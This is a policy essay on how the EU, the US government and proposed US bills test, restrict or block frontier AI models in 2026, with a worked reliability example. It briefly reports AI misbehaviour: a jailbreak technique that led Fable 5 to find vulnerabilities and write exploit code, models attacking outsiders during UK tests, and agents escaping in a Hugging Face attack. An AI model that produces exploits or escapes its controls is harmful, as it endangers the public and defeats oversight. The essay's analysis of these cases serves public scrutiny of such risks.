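Some features of the European rules resemble premarket approval. A developer has to finish its framework before releasing a model and deliver its safety argument by release day to an authority that can later remove the model from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, although developers would probably cite the research exemption. *Certified Safe* argued that any regulator able to force a recall is in effect an approval regulator. Before launching in Europe, a cautious company might well ask the Office informally whether it objects.

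But the company doesn't have to wait for an answer, so its model stays on sale even if the Office is slow. Under premarket approval, a slow or understaffed agency keeps products off the market. An open inquiry doesn't suspend a company's releases either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November while the Commission was still examining the company's earlier conduct. The power to recall a model is also of little use once the developer has published the weights.

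The European rules differ more clearly from American disclosure laws. The developer that accepted up to ten percentage points of added yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack could comply with California's law. If it has signed the Code, it must also show that its rule keeps the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can respond that the rule clearly fails to do so.

Less extreme cases would be harder for the Office to win, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum risk. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives a judge little help in choosing between a limit of 1% and one of 0.1%. The Code also often requires the "state of the art", defined as going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. This could be more useful, since the Office can point to a better method that already exists. Most company frameworks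 lack practices that a competitor has already adopted, so the Office could require many improvements before it had to devise any itself.

Experts may still disagree about the state of the art. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair who helped lead the drafting of the chapter, later wrote with colleagues that there is a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI. A developer with good lawyers could use that disagreement to defend a lenient threshold. The Commission has not yet ordered any company to tighten a threshold, so nobody knows how the courts would rule on such an order.

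Developers certify their own models under these rules, so the claim that the rules amount to premarket approval is mostly wrong. But the EU's AI Office can revisit a developer's decision about how much risk is acceptable, which an American state enforcing a disclosure law generally can't do.

### The example model

If the developer trained the example model with more than 10^25 operations and has signed the Code, it still isn't clear that wiping customers' records would count as a systemic risk. The Code lists unreliable performance as a possible source of systemic risk, and the model's failures could do $10 million of damage a day because so many people use it. But the risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can wipe records.

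If the risk does count, the developer can still choose a limit of one serious failure in 500 tasks. Its 3,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, so it has a twofold safety margin. It sends its report to the Office and releases the model the same day.

If two of the trials had failed, the developer could again loosen its limit to 1 in 450, but this would leave a margin of only about 5%. The Office would have good grounds to object to both the margin and the timing of the change.

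Suppose instead that all 3,000 trials were clean, and that the Office thinks the limit should be 1 in 10,000. The Office runs 3,000 trials of its own and will act only if it is 95% confident that the model exceeds that limit, which requires at least two failures. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, it has about an 80% chance of seeing that many. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, still twice the limit, the chance is only about 12%, and the model will probably stay on sale. A premarket agency with the same limit would have refused the model in either case.

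Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the Office takes 100 days to get the model withdrawn. If the $0.10 gain per task is the only benefit counted, society loses $900 million. The developer makes $50 million after paying its share of the cost of failures, so even the maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would take away that profit only if turnover were above about $1.7 billion.

If users gain a further $1.90 from each task, the withdrawal itself would harm society. The Office would have to decide whether to count those gains before it could say which limit was appropriate.

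## Government testing without a power to refuse

The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, but it normally receives the developer's safety argument only around the day of release. In the United States, officials can test a model before release, but the testing scheme gives them no right to block its release. The developer sets the safety threshold for release, receives the testers' findings and decides whether to release the model.

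The developer may still fix a flaw that government testers find, and officials can warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of attack before criminals use it. The testers may also know things that the company's staff don't, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. The arrangement fails when the developer and the testers disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

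### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

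By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing on classified systems and further tests after release, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST says the work drives "voluntary product improvements", which means the developer decides what to do about the results.

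CAISI has said little about how it tests unreleased models, but its published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models gives some idea. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI used nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, plus an internal test of converting software tools from one programming language to another. These tests rank models by ability but have no pass mark, and a high score could mean that a model is useful, dangerous or both.

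CAISI was soon able to publish much less. Days after it announced the May agreements, its staff were told to take the page down without an explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Officials were then arguing over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the security agencies. In June the White House directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

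The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release and can't block them. The main difference now is that it publishes more. After models attacked outsiders during its July tests, it described what each one had done and how its own test had gone wrong. Publishing results gives a tester without a veto some influence, because customers, investors and legislators can react to a bad one. If the results stay private, a developer that ignores them risks displeasing only the officials who have seen them.

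### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 extended government testing beyond CAISI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes it as largely an expansion of existing industry practice to more federal agencies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) places more emphasis on the order's new mechanisms, including classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

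Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* reproduces, gave officials 60 days to do two things. Under clause (a), they had to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered.

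Under clause (b), officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's first release to partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. For Mythos Preview, the government would have had access before 7 April, when Anthropic gave its first partners access. If a developer kept a model with partners for another month, officials would have up to 60 days to object before public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a single day would still comply with the order.

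Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had a 90-day window. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, he spoke to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the adviser David Sacks shortly beforehand, and a source said the president "just hates regulation". A practical argument against 90 days was that Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview only 63 days after announcing it. But 30 days is too short for some useful tests, such as the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, which took eight weeks.

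Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a veto, but section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on the order's 30-day limit to sue the government for keeping a model longer.

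| Decision | Who makes it under the order |
|---|---|
| Coverage | the NSA's director, using a secret threshold |
| Threshold | the developer, since the order sets no limit on risk |
| Evidence | the government runs a classified cyber benchmark; the developer runs its own tests |
| Verdict | the developer |
| Withdrawal | the developer, unless the government has power under another law |

The government uses the secret capability threshold to identify which models it wants to examine, not to determine which are safe to release. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was a mediocre hacker but gave expert help with a biological weapon.

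### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. It doesn't classify the framework, but an official said that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

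Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at a White House meeting the next day. According to their account in Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and these officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix any problems.

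The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because they can be nearly as capable as closed ones and nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion does protect small developers and researchers from a process they might not be able to afford.

Even the companies at the meeting have had trouble using the framework. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), also from Axios, reported in September that they couldn't photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. One source summarised its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The companies still didn't know exactly who would review their models or how to start the process.

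On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. The groups accept that some portions may need to stay secret but argue that the public should know the framework's standards, requirements and structure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also warn that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

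These companies include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Their models are excluded anyway, but a small company with a closed model can't plan a release around a review it has never read about. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that this lack of information will keep such companies from volunteering.

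The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons for secrecy. One good reason to hide the benchmark is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and escape coverage. A published threshold might also tell a hostile government which abilities American agencies fear or can't yet defend against. But these reasons don't apply to the rules for starting and ending a review or for handling a company's model. Drug companies know the FDA's procedures and agree on end points with it in advance, and this doesn't make the trials easier to pass.

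CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it apparently remained so in early December. A White House official said in September that work with companies to implement it was continuing. The government has reviewed models before release, including GPT-5.6 in June, but that was before the framework was finished. Outsiders can't tell how many models have been reviewed under the finished framework, or whether the results changed any of them.

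### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration required a licence for two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export-control law, which the order had not changed, rather than under the order itself.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. US officials and the UK institute had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Amazon researchers then found a narrower technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

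The department's letter on access by foreign nationals arrived on 12 June and took effect at once. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department's power over foreign users was therefore enough, in practice, to take a model off the American market. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving American customers.

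The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Anthropic had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the issues. A source close to the company said it had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

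Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique added little to what an attacker could already do. The department may have been applying a different standard, since a bypass that has so far produced only harmless output can still indicate that the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities are weaker than they look. The government did not specify its standard in either the order or the letter.

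It is also unclear how the government reached its decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if the department considered even extraordinarily strong safeguards inadequate for this model. CAISI's report would help to settle the matter, but it has not been published.

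The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology, and it had said in three earlier opinions that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive thrown out.

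On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

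Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon reported, and by the company's own measurement it works in over 99% of cases. No public evidence shows that the government required a 99% success rate, and Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what steps had satisfied officials.

Such a requirement would have been testable. By the 3/n rule, about 300 independent attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that the filter stops at least 99% of such attempts. But it would be a weak standard by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic says the rare successes give too little detail to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests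 than before, and a high blocking rate for one technique provides little evidence about the next one discovered.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary

This affected OpenAI within two weeks. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told staff that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). News broke on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

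That sounds a lot like permission, as did Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours lighter regulation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime".

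Kessler came close to confirming this in Congress. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway.

The critics may go somewhat too far. OpenAI was already working with the government on its release before the action against Anthropic, so fear may not fully explain its cooperation. The controls lasted 18 days, and a court might find that the department had no authority to impose them. A licensing system makes developers wait for a decision before every release, whereas the government has shown only that it will sometimes intervene. The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is also voluntary and relies on auditors and company boards.

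A developer can probably still decline the tests if its model doesn't worry anyone, but if officials are worried, releasing the model against their wishes would be unwise. Testing is therefore more voluntary than release. This arrangement has some of the disadvantages of premarket approval, including delay and dependence on officials, but no public standard or right of appeal. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

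Some of this would be easy to fix. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end. It proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Bills in Congress would go further by making testing compulsory.

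Even under better rules, the testers would still depend on the companies. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models, assign staff to work with government evaluators and supply computing power for their tests. CAISI may need that help to examine the largest models properly, but it will also find it harder to criticise a company that supplies it.

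### The example model

The example model does routine office tasks. If it is poor at hacking, it falls below the secret threshold and the government never tests it. The developer relies on its 3,000 clean trials and its limit of 1 in 500, and releases the model.

Suppose instead that the model is good enough at hacking to be covered, and that officials also test its everyday reliability, running 1,000 trials a day for 30 days. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, they will see about 30 serious failures. A model at society's limit of 1 in 10,000 would fail about three times in the same 30,000 trials, so the officials can be practically certain that this one exceeds the limit.

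The developer can use the same results to defend the release. With 30 failures in 30,000 trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 740, well within its own limit of 1 in 500. The government has ten times as much evidence as the developer had, but the developer can still put the model on sale the next day, after which customers and bystanders lose $9.5 million a day.

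If the government published its results, customers could weigh the harm before buying, as they could under a disclosure law. Otherwise, they would have to discover the failure rate themselves.

Officials might instead ask the developer to wait. Each day of delay would cost it $500,000 in profit, but a developer that remembered Fable 5 might agree. The delay's effect on society would again depend on how much users gain from each task, and the developer would have no published rule showing whether officials had counted those gains.

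## Outside verifiers and a reserve power to block a release

Federal testers have no right to stop a model's release, even if they find that the model exceeds a safe limit. Proposals in Congress would change this in two ways. Some would require developers to hire an independent verifier, usually a private body, to check their claims against a standard. Others would give the government a reserve power to block, under which a developer may release a model unless the government can show that it is seriously dangerous.

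The most detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, includes both outside verifiers and a reserve power to block a release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. It develops part of a discussion draft they had published in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

### Who licenses the verifiers and sets the standard

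Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

Only the largest developers would need a verifier. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it would require a verifier for developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A developer with $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The June draft would have required a verifier for any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in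 the previous year.

An annual audit of this kind resembles the one Illinois will require, and a developer with a lax framework can pass it. A verifier would also have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. The verifier could then tell a developer that its threshold was too lenient.

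The test sets no maximum risk or confidence threshold, and it could be permissive. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year and carries a 5% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model passes. A verifier who thought the chance was 11% would fail it, and nobody has a method that can reliably tell 5% from 11%. The Under Secretary would also issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include stricter limits, but the bill doesn't specify their content.

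### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The developer would choose from licensed verifiers and would presumably pay the one it chose. The FRONTIER Act forbids any financial interest between a developer and the auditor who does its annual compliance audit, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. It leaves most such rules for verifiers to the Under Secretary.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as a way to build a competitive market. Competition might produce better tests, but the verifiers' customers are the companies being judged, and a verifier known for being strict could lose business to a faster one. There are perhaps five possible customers, so losing even one would substantially reduce a verifier's revenue.

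The threat of losing a licence creates the opposite incentive. Under the June draft, the government had to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky. The FRONTIER Act exempts a verifier that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is an improvement because it gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing.

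The bill, however, makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the business without some protection, because one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But under this rule a verifier that was merely careless could lose its licence without having to pay damages.

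In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes stronger protection against lenient verifiers. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would pay the verifiers. The regulator would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. The regulator would also review assessments of the same developer that differed markedly. An experiment with pollution auditors, described in the next section, suggests that such changes to auditors' pay can make their reports more honest.

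### What a verifier needs to see

A verifier that can only send requests to the finished model learns roughly what a customer could learn. To look for hidden abilities and aims, it needs a version without safeguards, details of how the developer trained the model and, if possible, access to the model's internal workings.

The verifier also needs to see what the company did. Logs of internal use may record incidents that no test provoked, and staff may know which tests the company ran but left out of its report.

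As written, the FRONTIER Act would give outside verifiers broad access. A developer would have to provide unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment, including information about internal use. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential information. If it limited the verifier's access significantly, the verifier would have to describe the limit in its report. Refusing access could cost the developer $1 million a day, a modest sum for a company with billions in revenue, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

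### What happens after a bad finding

Suppose a verifier concludes that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, the process would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with the corrective actions it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do.
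3. The verifier has seven days to say whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The developer can release the model at any point in this process, and the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. If the developer has also broken the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, the Attorney General can seek a fine or a court order. Otherwise, the pressure to act on the finding comes from publicity and the threat of an emergency order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The June draft instead required verifiers to refer such a risk to the Attorney General within seven days, and only if it came from a breach of the law's requirements.

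Reports must come at least every six months, so a developer that moved as fast as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview could release a model and replace it between two regular reports. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. Neither rule requires a developer to wait for the result before releasing a model.

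### Government examiners first

ARI's blueprint has three phases. In the first, government examiners carry out every assessment, because ARI thinks "no healthy IVO [independent verification organisation] market exists today". The second phase begins once the regulator certifies that enough capable private bodies exist to assess a given danger, such as cyberattacks. The developer then hires one of them, and the government continues its own examination alongside. In the third phase, two private bodies examine each danger. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

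Even then, private verifiers would judge only whether a developer had followed its framework. The government would always decide whether the framework was adequate, and it would keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff remained able to check the verifiers' work. The regulator would also set the minimum standard and could never reduce the margin of safety it required. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets private verifiers decide whether a framework is adequate, which depends more on political judgement than on technical skill.

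ARI goes further than its description of government as a backstop suggests. It says that if a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they resolve the dispute. Inconclusive evidence would then keep the developer from proceeding, as it would under premarket approval.

The group has some political support for government standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

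### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces the text with clause-by-clause comments (Khan, 2026). The company wants Congress to require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before the most capable models are released to the public. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and then decide whether to release the model.

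If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also asks for annual outside audits, assessors certified by CAISI, and a federal law that replaces state rules on the same risks.

Khan regards allowing release after a missed deadline as a central weakness, because the requirement would have the least force when CAISI was busiest. Developers might benefit without doing anything wrong. If five companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could examine only three, two models would go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan instead suggests a time-limited extension, which would prevent indefinite delays but not reward developers for CAISI's lack of staff.

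Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* came out eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. According to Khan, it proposes a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. Both companies therefore want the government to test models, but they disagree about whether it should be able to act on the results.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would let the government act against an imminent threat of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, and would give a judge a role. This power is narrower than the comparison with aviation suggests, because a model would go on sale unless the government showed that it was dangerous.

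### The missing methods, thresholds and assessors

All these proposals require people to measure things that nobody yet measures well. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or self-improving AI, that OpenAI never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its proposed duties depend, and that very few organizations are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Defining such terms can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

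CAISI would write many of the missing methods with the companies it would measure. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since developers employ most of the experts. Khan wants published methods, independent checks and a final version written by the public body, because whoever defines how danger is measured largely decides what counts as dangerous.

Khan also questions whether a private market is needed. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials could probably begin sooner and would not depend on developers for fees. The argument is weaker if each developer releases several models a year and runs others internally, which is why ARI expects to need private help eventually.

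The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of verifiers by delaying the requirement to hire one. A developer doesn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client, so the requirement never takes effect if no applicant qualifies.

The office that would grant the licences also has problems. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions, yet requires the Under Secretary to write several sets of regulations within 180 days. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, while the later bill authorises no budget for the office and lets it charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

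A delay matters more if Congress removes state rules in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The ban has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish the frameworks the federal law requires. For up to a year, neither level of government could enforce a framework. Congress could close this gap by ending each state duty only when the federal one takes effect.

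### How a power to block reverses the burden of proof

An agency with a reserve power can use the same safety limit and confidence threshold as an agency that approves models, but it must show that a model is above the limit, whereas approval requires showing that the model is below it. If the limit is one serious failure in 10,000 tasks and the confidence threshold is 95%, a model exactly at the limit would fail three times on average in 30,000 trials. No failures would be good evidence that a model is below the limit. Seven or more would be good evidence that it is above, since a model at the limit would fail that often only about 3% of the time.

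| Serious failures in 30,000 trials | What the trials establish | If the developer must prove safety | If the government must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the model is below the limit | release | release |
| 1 to 6 | neither | withhold | release |
| 7 or more | the model is above the limit | withhold | block |

A model in the middle row can be quite dangerous. One that fails at twice the allowed rate would produce six or fewer failures about 61% of the time, and the government would then have to leave it on the market. More trials would narrow the range, but a government that has to prove danger also has to get access to the model and run the trials.

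### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or channels, and it would normally also cover modified versions of the model.

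The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary "shall bear the burden" of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

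The burden on the government is lighter than it first appears, because the bill doesn't define "adequate evidence" and the hearing officer would work for the Secretary whose order was in dispute. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A Secretary could use that reading to block a model that most people would not consider an emergency, and a developer would answer that it makes "imminent" meaningless.

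Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order under this bill until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Fable 5 export controls lasted 18 days, so an equally short order could end before any court reviewed it. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would consider whether the Secretary had acted reasonably, without deciding anew whether the model was dangerous.

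ARI would bring in a court sooner. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed time. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The government would carry the burden of proof under either proposal but would not need anything like 95% confidence.

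The FRONTIER Act would still improve on what happened to Fable 5. Each order would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any possible fix. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The bill would also bar every other federal action that restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the Fable 5 controls, though, because officials could have cited a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign military intelligence.

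### Objections to Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. One objection is that a threat may become imminent only when it is too late to stop. Someone who used a model to design a pathogen might need months of laboratory work before anyone was in danger, and an order issued once the danger was imminent could not recall published weights.

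The best defense of a narrow trigger is that it keeps officials from blocking a model because they dislike its developer or want to favour a competitor, and a judge can hold them to it. Anthropic had reason to want such limits after the government took two of its models off the market without specifying a standard. The government might also argue that the danger begins with the release if tests show that the model gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, though a court might not accept that. Congress could settle the question by letting the government block any model that fails a specified safety test, which is closer to what Anthropic's framework proposed in June.

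The size of the harm is also a problem, because the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of both figures. Officials could have acted under such a trigger only by arguing that agents able to escape once might do something much worse next time, which is reasonable but depends on a forecast.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects on more practical grounds that the federal proposals, and similar ones from California's governor, leave unclear what evidence would justify a shutdown, and that nobody has tested the procedure. Regular drills could at least show whether a developer can switch off a model quickly without cutting off a hospital that depends on it. The FRONTIER Act does require the Secretary, before making a final order, to apply any relevant methods the department has published, but it doesn't require the department to publish any.

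### Who would decide, and where the bills stand

| Decision | Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | ARI's blueprint | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Congress, by computing power, revenue and spending | Congress, by computing power | Congress, with updates by the regulator | Congress, for the most capable models |
| Threshold | Congress sets a general test; the Under Secretary adds minimum rules | Congress | the regulator | the developer |
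| Evidence | the verifier, using approved methods | the Secretary of Commerce | government examiners, later with verifiers | CAISI and the developer |
| Verdict | the developer | the developer, unless the Secretary blocks the model | the developer, within the regulator's standards | the developer |
| Withdrawal | the developer | the Secretary, with later court review | an official for 72 hours, then a court | the developer |

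Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | discussion draft published in June |
| FRONTIER Act | introduced in the House on 23 July; Trahan put forward revisions in November |
| Ted Lieu's shutdown bill | made public in July |
| Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill | stopped on 29 September |
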